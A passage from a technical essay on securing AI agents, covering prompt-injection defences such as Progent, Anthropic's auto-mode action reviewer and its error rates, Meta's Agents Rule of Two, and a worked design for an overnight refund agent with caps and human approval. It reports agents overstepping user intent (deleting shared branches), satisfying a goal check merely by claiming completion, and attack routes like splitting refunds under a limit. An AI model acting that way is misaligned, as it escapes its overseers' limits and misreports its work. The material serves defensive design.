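Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results are now mostly of historical interest because later models resist the same attacks much better, even without added defenses.

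In these tests the software approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues present this as the worst case, but it also means that the solver's guarantee did not help lower the attack success rate to 1.0%. That reduction came from the model that wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the model's first policy was not updated, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the policies.

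*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) later tested Progent on harder tasks. Its 60 tasks took about seven steps on average, gave the agent about 33 tools, and required it to change its plan along the way. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change.

| Model | Tasks completed without Progent | With Progent | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
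| GPT-4o | 53.33% | 6.67% | 37.80% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.67% | 25.00% | 20.61% | 1.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.00% | 13.33% | 11.89% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.00% | 3.33% | 11.91% | 0.52% |

*Task completion is for runs without an attack.*

Attacks still failed with Progent, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. A low attack rate has little value if the agent can do almost no work. CaMeL, another defence in the same test, blocked every attack, but the agent using it completed no tasks.

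This is evidence against policies that a model writes as it goes along. It applies much less to a short fixed policy for refunds, though *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes in those too. The same paper notes that Progent checks only tool calls, not the text an agent produces. A serving agent sends that text to the caller, who may be the attacker, so the retailer also needs rules for its lookup tools to keep private data from reaching a reply.

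### What a reviewing model sees and blocks

A reviewing model can at least try to judge whether a complaint is believable, which no rule about sums and accounts can do. Anthropic built auto mode to review coding actions, and in August 2026 announced it as the default for several subscription plans.

Auto mode first applies ordinary rules, which let read-only tools and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. The reviewing model examines the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and delegation to other agents. Anthropic's original version ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model.

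The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which is where injected instructions usually arrive. In one of Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it saw everything. However, without this information, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. A separate probe scans tool results for injections and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

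Claude Code's goal evaluator also shows why the agent's explanations are a problem. It relies on what the agent has put into the conversation to decide whether the agent has reached a goal. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a goal such as "finish the project" doesn't work, because the agent can satisfy it just by saying the project is finished.

Auto mode has more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example by disabling logs), using things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The reviewer then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action, and it is supposed to interpret that authorisation narrowly. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent tried to delete branches on a shared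 server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

Anthropic has since added hard denials for actions that the reviewer should not approve even if the user asks for them. These actions include sending code or secrets outside, and organisations can add their own denials.

### How often auto mode gets it wrong

The reviewer works in two steps. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first step flagged.

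| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that somebody noticed, and less obvious mistakes may be harder to catch.

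In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewing model allowed a dangerous action, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

The second step makes auto mode far less annoying for developers, because the first step alone blocks one in twelve harmless actions. A retailer that can hold blocked refunds until morning might prefer to use only the first step, since a delayed refund costs less than a fraudulent one.

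Newer results are somewhat better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally chose the mode themselves, so differences in the kind of work they were doing may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

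A reviewer that reads only commands can also miss harm that depends on the files they act on. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up a project before rebuilding it. The command normally deletes temporary files, but it deletes the source code in a folder where someone has changed the project's build instructions. On tasks of this kind, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of cases under six existing approval systems. One of these was Anthropic's auto mode, but it was tested with a substitute reviewing model, so the results don't measure how often harm occurs with the deployed product.

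Wu and colleagues instead run each command in an isolated container, show a reviewer what changed, and undo the changes if the reviewer objects. This reduced harm to 7.8% on a benchmark they built. The method wouldn't work for refunds, because it can't undo a bank transfer. But a narrow refund tool needs it less, because the reviewer can read the amount and the account in the tool call.

### After the third refusal

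When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. In headless mode there is no user to ask, so it fails closed by ending the process, whereas Gemini CLI did not fail closed.

If a serving agent handles every marketplace in one process, a caller who provokes three refusals in a row can shut out all the other callers. The retailer could avoid this by giving each task its own process, as long as it still counts each login's refusals across all processes.

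### Whose wishes the reviewer checks

Auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user wanted. On a serving agent it isn't obvious who the user is.

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction appears to the second agent as the user's message, so tasks "look fully authorized". Auto mode therefore reviews the task when it is delegated, while it can still tell that the first agent chose the instruction.

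A retailer that adopted the same design would have to decide whether the software should treat the caller's message as a user message or a tool result. If it is treated as a user message, a request to pay a refund into a new account looks authorised. If it is treated as a tool result, the reviewer never sees it and can't tell which refund the caller requested. When Anthropic tried showing the reviewer only tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

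The retailer could instead show the reviewer the retailer's standing instructions as the source of authority and label the caller's message as an unverified claim. This is probably the best of these arrangements, but it lets the attacker write text that the reviewer reads, which Anthropic took care to prevent. Anthropic's published error rates also wouldn't apply to it.

### The Agents Rule of Two

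Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide when an agent needs an approver at all. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The reasoning is that a serious attack requires an agent to read hostile text, have access to something valuable, and be able to affect the outside world, so removing any one of these blocks the attack. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act autonomously and requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

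A serving agent has the first property by definition, so its operator can give it only one of the other two. Without sensitive access, the retailer's agent could give out opening hours and file complaints for staff to read. Without the power to act, it could look up orders but not refund them.

The second arrangement is less safe than it sounds, because a reply to a caller is itself external communication. Meta's example is a travel assistant that holds the private data of the person it is talking to, so its replies reveal only that person's own data. Jarvis answered a stranger's questions from another man's mailbox and disclosed that man's bank details just by replying. To serve the rule's purpose, the retailer's lookup tool would have to return only what the caller is entitled to see.

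An agent that pays refunds needs all three properties, so whether it can run without a human approver depends on what counts as reliable validation. Meta prefers human approval and traditional software guardrails, and treats reviewing models as a subject for further research. That seems right on the present evidence. A fixed limit on the amount and destination of refunds removes most of the agent's power to do harm, whatever the model outputs. A reviewing model that missed 17% of overeager actions is useful as an additional check but hard to call reliable.

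Evoke Security (2025), which sells security services, objects that relying on a person to approve actions "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Anthropic's experiment with the testers supports this. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule is a poor fit for background processes in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective", as it is in an unattended service. The rule also isn't meant to prevent mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker's involvement, such as misplacing a decimal point.

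The rule also treats each property as all or nothing, so an agent that can refund €5 counts the same as one that can refund €5,000. An operator who applies the rule to each agent separately can miss a dangerous chain of agents. The two agents in Google's code repository might each have passed on their own, but together they had all three properties.

### Five refunds of €48

A caller who can't get a €240 refund because of the retailer's €50 limit can ask for €48 five times. Each request satisfies the rule, because a Progent rule checks only the arguments of the current call. The retailer can stop this by having the refund tool keep a running total for each order, much as banks limit daily withdrawals, but the retailer has to think of every total it needs to track in advance.

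Some harmful sequences are harder to express as a sum. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples, neither involving an attacker. In the first, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network gradually gives the emergency services lower priority. Every step passes its local check, but the network ends up missing a mandatory recovery time. In the second, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges. Each decision is justified by itself, but together they break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation.

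Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues argue that tool protocols determine which actions an agent can take, while laws and standards determine which sequences of actions are acceptable, and that "No deployed mechanism connects the two". Running totals are a small exception. Auto mode is also a partial exception, because its reviewer sees the earlier tool calls in a session, treats a chain of commands as a single action, and examines agent-written programs before they run. Neither would detect a pattern spread across several agents.

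The proposed remedy is to check the whole sequence, as it develops, against the rules that govern the system. The proposal is a direction for research and includes no experiments. Software for translating written standards into formal rules can't guarantee that the result is complete or faithful to the original, which the proposal identifies as a serious obstacle. An engineer can write such rules by hand for one agent, and earlier work has enforced some at run time. Preventing harm that arises from several agents working together remains an unsolved problem.

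The nearest experimental evidence is for a different method, *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), which records the order of an agent's tool calls and the source of each argument, and learns from past runs what legitimate work looks like. For instance, forwarding an email and then deleting it is possible but unusual, and may mean an attacker is hiding evidence. Fixed checks make the final decision, together with a language model in unclear cases. On the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

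That is decent evidence that the order of actions and the origin of data reveal attacks that a single call does not, but it isn't evidence that software can enforce a hospital's observation rule. Agent-Sentry learns what is usual, so it could classify a forbidden sequence of ordinary discharges as normal. Sequeira and colleagues, like the developers of Progent, also trust the user who makes the request. Their results, like the published rates for Progent and auto mode, therefore don't show how often the software would stop a caller who simply asks for somebody else's refund.

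## A worked design: a refund agent that runs overnight

Suppose the furniture retailer lets its agent handle refund requests from 20 partner marketplaces between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when no staff are at work. The design below enforces every limit in ordinary software, so the limits still apply even if a caller deceives the model. The amounts, times and counts are illustrative, and a real retailer would set them from its own sales records.

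### Four classes of action

The retailer first decides what should happen to each action when nobody is there to approve it.

| Class | Action | What the software does at night |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | A marketplace looks up an order that it sold | Returns the items, price and delivery status |
| Run within limits | Refund of up to €50 per order, to the original payment method | Accepts the refund if every check passes |
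| Hold for staff | Refund that takes the order's total above €50 | Records the request and pays nothing |
| Not exposed | Change of payout account | Has no tool for it |

The €50 limit applies to the running total for each order. The retailer restricts what each order lookup returns, because nobody can take back disclosed data. It did not put lookups in a stricter class because marketplaces need them all night.

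The agent should have no tool for changing payout accounts, because the refund rule depends on them. An attacker who could change the account on file could then request an ordinary refund to the "original" payment method. Withholding the tool is safer than writing a rule against such changes, since a rule may contain a mistake. The drawback is that shoppers who have closed their old accounts must wait for staff. The agent also gets no tool for any action that nobody has classified.

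### Preview, commit and request keys

The agent sends each request to a separate refund service as typed fields: an order number in a fixed format, an amount in whole cents and a reason from a short list. The shopper's complaint goes into a text field that the model and the staff can read but the refund service does not use. If the complaint includes a request to pay a new account, the model has no field for the account details.

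The marketplaces have to send their requests in a matching form. AGNTCY points out that an A2A request has no field for the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the message. It suggests an extension in which callers declare the operation, provided the declaration can only narrow what they are already allowed to do. No such extension exists yet, but a retailer with 20 known partners can agree on a format with them.

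A refund then takes two calls:

1. The preview call contains the order number, amount and reason. The service checks them and returns the likely outcome, the exact sum, the last digits of the card and a preview number that is valid for five minutes. No money moves.
2. The commit call contains only the preview number and a request key. It has no amount field, so neither the caller nor the model can change the sum at this stage. The service repeats its checks, because the order may have changed, and then accepts, holds or refuses the refund.

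The preview catches some of the errors an employee would have noticed. If a marketplace sends "45" and means euros, the preview shows €0.45, and the marketplace's software can stop before committing the refund. But a caller can't authorize a payment on the retailer's behalf by confirming its own preview. ServiceNow's product wrongly accepted that kind of confirmation. Previews also let an attacker test the rules without committing a refund, so they count towards each caller's request limit and don't reveal how much the service can still pay that day.

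A request key is a random identifier that the marketplace creates once for each refund and repeats whenever it retries. If the connection drops after the service accepts a refund but before the reply arrives, the marketplace sends the same key again, and the service returns its earlier answer instead of accepting a second refund. If the key arrives with a different preview number, the service reports an error.

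A careless marketplace might create a new key for every retry. The limit per order would still stop a second refund of €45, because the total would be €90, but it would allow a second refund of €20. Staff would have to find that duplicate in the log.

### The €240 request at 3 a.m.

The refund request for the cracked table is above the limit, so the commit call returns a "held for approval" reply with a reference number, a deadline and the sum paid so far, which is zero. A plain refusal might cause the marketplace's software to drop the request or keep retrying it, and a plain success message might cause it to tell the shopper that her money is on its way.

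The draft standard *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes how to handle this reply. It builds on an interface through which software queries a policy service about whether an action is allowed. The service can deny the action and indicate that the software may request approval. The denial stands while the request is pending. Once somebody approves, the software queries the service again, and the service can still deny the action.

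The second query lets the retailer catch a refund that another channel has already paid. McGuinness's draft also gives each request a handle that survives a restart, so one program can file the request at 3 a.m. and another can pick it up at 9. The draft deliberately leaves out how approvers find and answer waiting requests, so the retailer has to build its own screen for that.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login and authorisation standards, made the profile an official working group draft in June. Its announcement gives the example of an agent that must wait for a manager's approval before paying a supplier more than a set amount. The announcement includes no results from real use, and testing between different products is still to come.

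A2A has no state for waiting on the operator, so the retailer's agent completes the A2A task with a receipt for the held request. This avoids leaving a connection open until morning. A badly written program could treat "completed" as "paid", which is another reason to include the sum in the receipt. The marketplace can check the reference number later in a new task.

A held request lapses after 72 hours. The service then treats it as refused and notifies the marketplace. A request held since 8 p.m. on Friday is 61 hours old when staff arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday. If Monday is a public holiday, the request lapses before staff return on Tuesday, 85 hours after it was held, so the retailer may prefer to count only working hours.

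Unlike large refunds, which lapse if nobody reviews them, small refunds go out by default. The service accepts them at night but sends them to the payment system at 10 a.m. on the next working day, which gives staff an hour to read the log and cancel anything suspicious. Without this delay, staff would mostly use the log to explain losses, since a retailer can't easily recall a refund once it has sent the money.

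The refund service writes the log, and the agent can't edit it. Each entry lists the caller, the order, the typed fields, the complaint, the rule that decided the outcome, any approver and the request key. Staff can cancel a single refund, or every pending refund from one marketplace.

### Credentials for one task

The design uses separate identities for reading orders and paying refunds. The agent's read identity can fetch orders sold by the logged-in marketplace but can't change them. The refund service has a write identity that can pay up to €50 per order to the original payment method. Larger refunds need a third identity that only the staff's approval screen can use. An attacker who took complete control of the agent's machine therefore still couldn't pay out €240.

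For each task, the retailer's software also issues a credential that specifies the marketplace, the order and the maximum refund, and expires after five minutes. If an injected instruction makes the agent try to refund a different order, the refund service rejects the call. When a manager approves a held refund, the software issues a new credential, because the one issued at 3 a.m. has expired.

AGNTCY calls its approach task-based access control, but so far the working part only controls access to tools. An administrator writes rules that set each named tool to "allow", "deny" or "needs approval". The software checks these rules at every call, so a manager who sees something odd at midnight can set the refund tool to "deny" and block the next refund.

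These rules depend on the tool's name, so a rule for "refund" can't distinguish €35 from €5,000. The retailer needs one tool whose own code rejects anything above €50, and a second tool, which always needs approval, for larger refunds. AGNTCY also sketches a credential tied to a single task, with a named action, a named resource and a short lifetime, but says its software doesn't issue one yet, so the retailer would have to build that. AGNTCY's article explains the reasoning clearly but reports no tests of the rules or the credential.

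The five-minute lifetime comes from *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025). The paper recommends limiting tokens for payments and identity documents to between 30 seconds and five minutes, and narrowing each token to something like "payment of $1000 to Hotel X on Date Y". It also recommends sending sensitive data directly between the user and the service provider. The retailer's design follows this by refunding the card on file, so no agent handles a card number.

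Another of their proposals adds a task state in which A2A waits for the user's explicit consent. It suits this service less well because the user here is the shopper, who has already asked for the refund.

The evidence for the seven proposals is thin. Louck and colleagues support them with earlier literature and one demonstration, in which an agent extracted a secret that another agent had instructions to keep. They don't report how many attempts this took or test whether any of the proposals would have prevented it. Their follow-up, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025), reports attacks on implementations of two other protocols, CORAL and ACP, but assesses A2A only from the literature.

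Short token lifetimes are still useful, because a thief can't use an expired token. They don't stop a manipulated agent, which can open a new task and get a new token, so the retailer needs other limits for that case.

### Asking a manager by phone

The retailer may not want every large request to wait until morning. It could send a few to a manager's phone for approval through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) set out in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*. CIBA lets a person use one device to approve a request that started on another. One of the standard's examples is a shopper who uses her own phone to approve a payment at a shop's till.

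For the refund, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The retailer's approval software sends its login service an identifier for the manager and a short message about the refund.
2. The login service returns a request number and an expiry time, and sends a prompt to the manager's phone.
3. The manager proves her identity on the phone and then approves or declines.
4. The approval software collects the result, which is a token if she approved, and otherwise a notice that the request is pending, denied or expired.

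Only a token counts as approval. The marketplace can't see or answer the approval prompt, which removes the flaw in ServiceNow's confirmation step. But CIBA lets the requesting software name the person to ask. The retailer has to set that name in code, or a caller might persuade the model to send the prompt to an accomplice.

CIBA's optional "binding message" normally appears on both devices, so the shopper can see that the prompt on her phone belongs to the till in front of her. Overnight, nobody is looking at the first device, so the retailer can use the message to state the order and the amount instead. ConnectID (2026) requires the message in its version of the flow, as a readable statement of purpose.

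A model shouldn't write that statement, because a manipulated model could describe a €900 refund as €90. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) propose that the service that will carry out the action sign a description of it, which the agent has to pass on unchanged. The approver's screen may rely only on the signed description, and the resulting token covers only that operation. For the retailer, the refund service would sign "€240, order 18233", and the manager's approval would apply only to that refund. The proposal is an early draft, so the retailer would probably have to build this itself too.

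Even with an honest description, phone approval can fail in several ways, most commonly through delay. In an example from Fernandez and colleagues, a request expires after two minutes, which is long enough for someone standing at a till but not for someone asleep. Software can ask for a longer period, but the login service doesn't have to grant it. If the request expires, the refund stays on hold until morning.

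An attacker can also flood the manager with prompts. CIBA has an optional defence, a secret code that the user must supply before anyone can send her a prompt. The requesting software must ask her for the code each time and may not store it. This works for a customer on the phone to a call centre, but the retailer would have to wake its manager to ask for the code before sending a prompt. The retailer needs a simpler limit, such as two prompts a night, with everything else left for the morning.

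The morning queue also needs limits. If each marketplace may have three requests on hold, 20 marketplaces can create 60, which would take two hours to review at two minutes each. Anthropic's testers became less careful as the prompts piled up, so one employee probably shouldn't review all 60.

Louck and colleagues suggest reducing this fatigue by letting a user approve a series of related transactions at once. That makes sense for a traveller who asked for a flight, a hotel and a taxi and can see whether they fit together. Refund requests from different marketplaces are unrelated, and someone who approved all 60 at once would approve any fraudulent ones along with the rest.

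### The worst case in euros

The refund service also enforces two daily caps on refunds that staff haven't approved: €500 for each marketplace and €2,000 overall. Suppose attackers control all 20 marketplaces' agents and the model agrees to everything they ask. With only the marketplace cap, they could take 20 × €500 = €10,000 a day. The overall cap reduces this to €2,000, so if nobody notices for two days, the retailer loses at most €4,000.

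In general, for *n* compromised callers, a cap of *c* per caller, an overall cap of *C* and *d* days before anyone notices:

Loss ≤ *d* × min(*C*, *n* × *c*)

The formula doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation, so the limit stays at €4,000 even if an attacker makes a thousand attempts or writes a perfect injection. A more resistant model still helps because it makes the worst case less likely.

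This holds only if the code counts correctly. If the cap resets at midnight, the attackers can take €6,000 in the 48 hours from Monday noon to Wednesday noon, because that period includes parts of three calendar days. The service should therefore count the refunds of the past 24 hours. It also has to check the cap and reserve the money in a single database step, as with the insurer's used authorisations, or two copies of the service could together exceed the cap.

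The calculation leaves out refunds that staff approve by mistake. A manager who approves a false claim for €900 adds €900 to the loss.

Attackers would also find it hard to collect the €2,000. At €50 per order, a thief needs 40 orders a day and either access to the cards that paid for them or accomplices among the shoppers. The difficulty of collecting the money doesn't matter to someone who only wants to hurt the retailer.

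Caps can also help someone notice a problem sooner. If the retailer normally refunds about €600 a day this way, the service can alert the manager at €1,000. If she responds before 10 a.m., she can cancel every refund that hasn't gone out, and the retailer may lose nothing.

### Losses that the caps don't limit

An attacker who steals €300 a day on top of normal refunds may never trigger the alert, because the daily total stays below €1,000. Over 30 days, this fraud costs the retailer €9,000. A daily cap limits the total loss only if somebody eventually notices the fraud, so the retailer also needs a monthly cap and an employee who compares refunds with returned or damaged goods.

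The caps don't count disclosed data. If each marketplace may look up 200 orders a day, 20 compromised marketplaces can read 4,000 orders a day. Limiting each credential to a single order doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can open a new task for each order. A lower limit on lookups would help, but leaving names and addresses out of the results would protect customers better. A stolen list of tables and delivery dates is much less harmful than one that also identifies customers who will be away from home when their table arrives.

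The caps can also hurt honest callers. Four compromised marketplaces that each reach their €500 cap can use up the whole €2,000, leaving nothing for the other 16 until the window moves on. A lower cap per caller reduces this risk but also restricts honest marketplaces on a busy night.

| Cap per marketplace | Compromised marketplaces needed to use up €2,000 | €50 refunds available to each marketplace |
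|---|---|---|
| €500 | 4 | 10 |
| €200 | 10 | 4 |
| €100 | 20 | 2 |

With a cap of €100, no marketplace can take another's share, but each can make only two refunds of €50. About €200 seems a better compromise if most marketplaces have few claims a night. The service can also hold refunds above either cap instead of refusing them. Each marketplace has three reserved places in the queue, so attackers can delay an honest request but can't push it out.

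### OWASP, NIST and the EU AI Act

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, published a list of the top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. The retailer can use it to look for gaps but can't pass or fail it, because it only lists risks. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the entries.

The design handles tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, fairly well because its tools can do little. Separate identities and short-lived credentials address identity and privilege abuse. The design doesn't prevent goal hijacking, in which injected text redirects the agent, but it limits the damage.

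Supply-chain compromise is a more serious gap. All the caps are in the refund service, so an attacker who inserts malicious code into that service can remove them. A second limit set with the payment company would still apply, so the retailer should ask for one, even if it is higher and less precise than the service's caps.

In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still collecting ideas for future guidance on securing agents, so the retailer could not have measured its design against that guidance. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes a submission made that month in response to NIST's request for ideas.

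Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Furniture refunds aren't on the high-risk list, so the requirement almost certainly doesn't apply to this agent. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

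Article 14 requires developers to build a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The retailer's log, approval screen and "deny" setting would meet part of the requirement. If the retailer also let the agent decide which shoppers qualify for credit, Article 14 would probably apply, and someone would need to be able to step in while the agent was making those decisions, including overnight.
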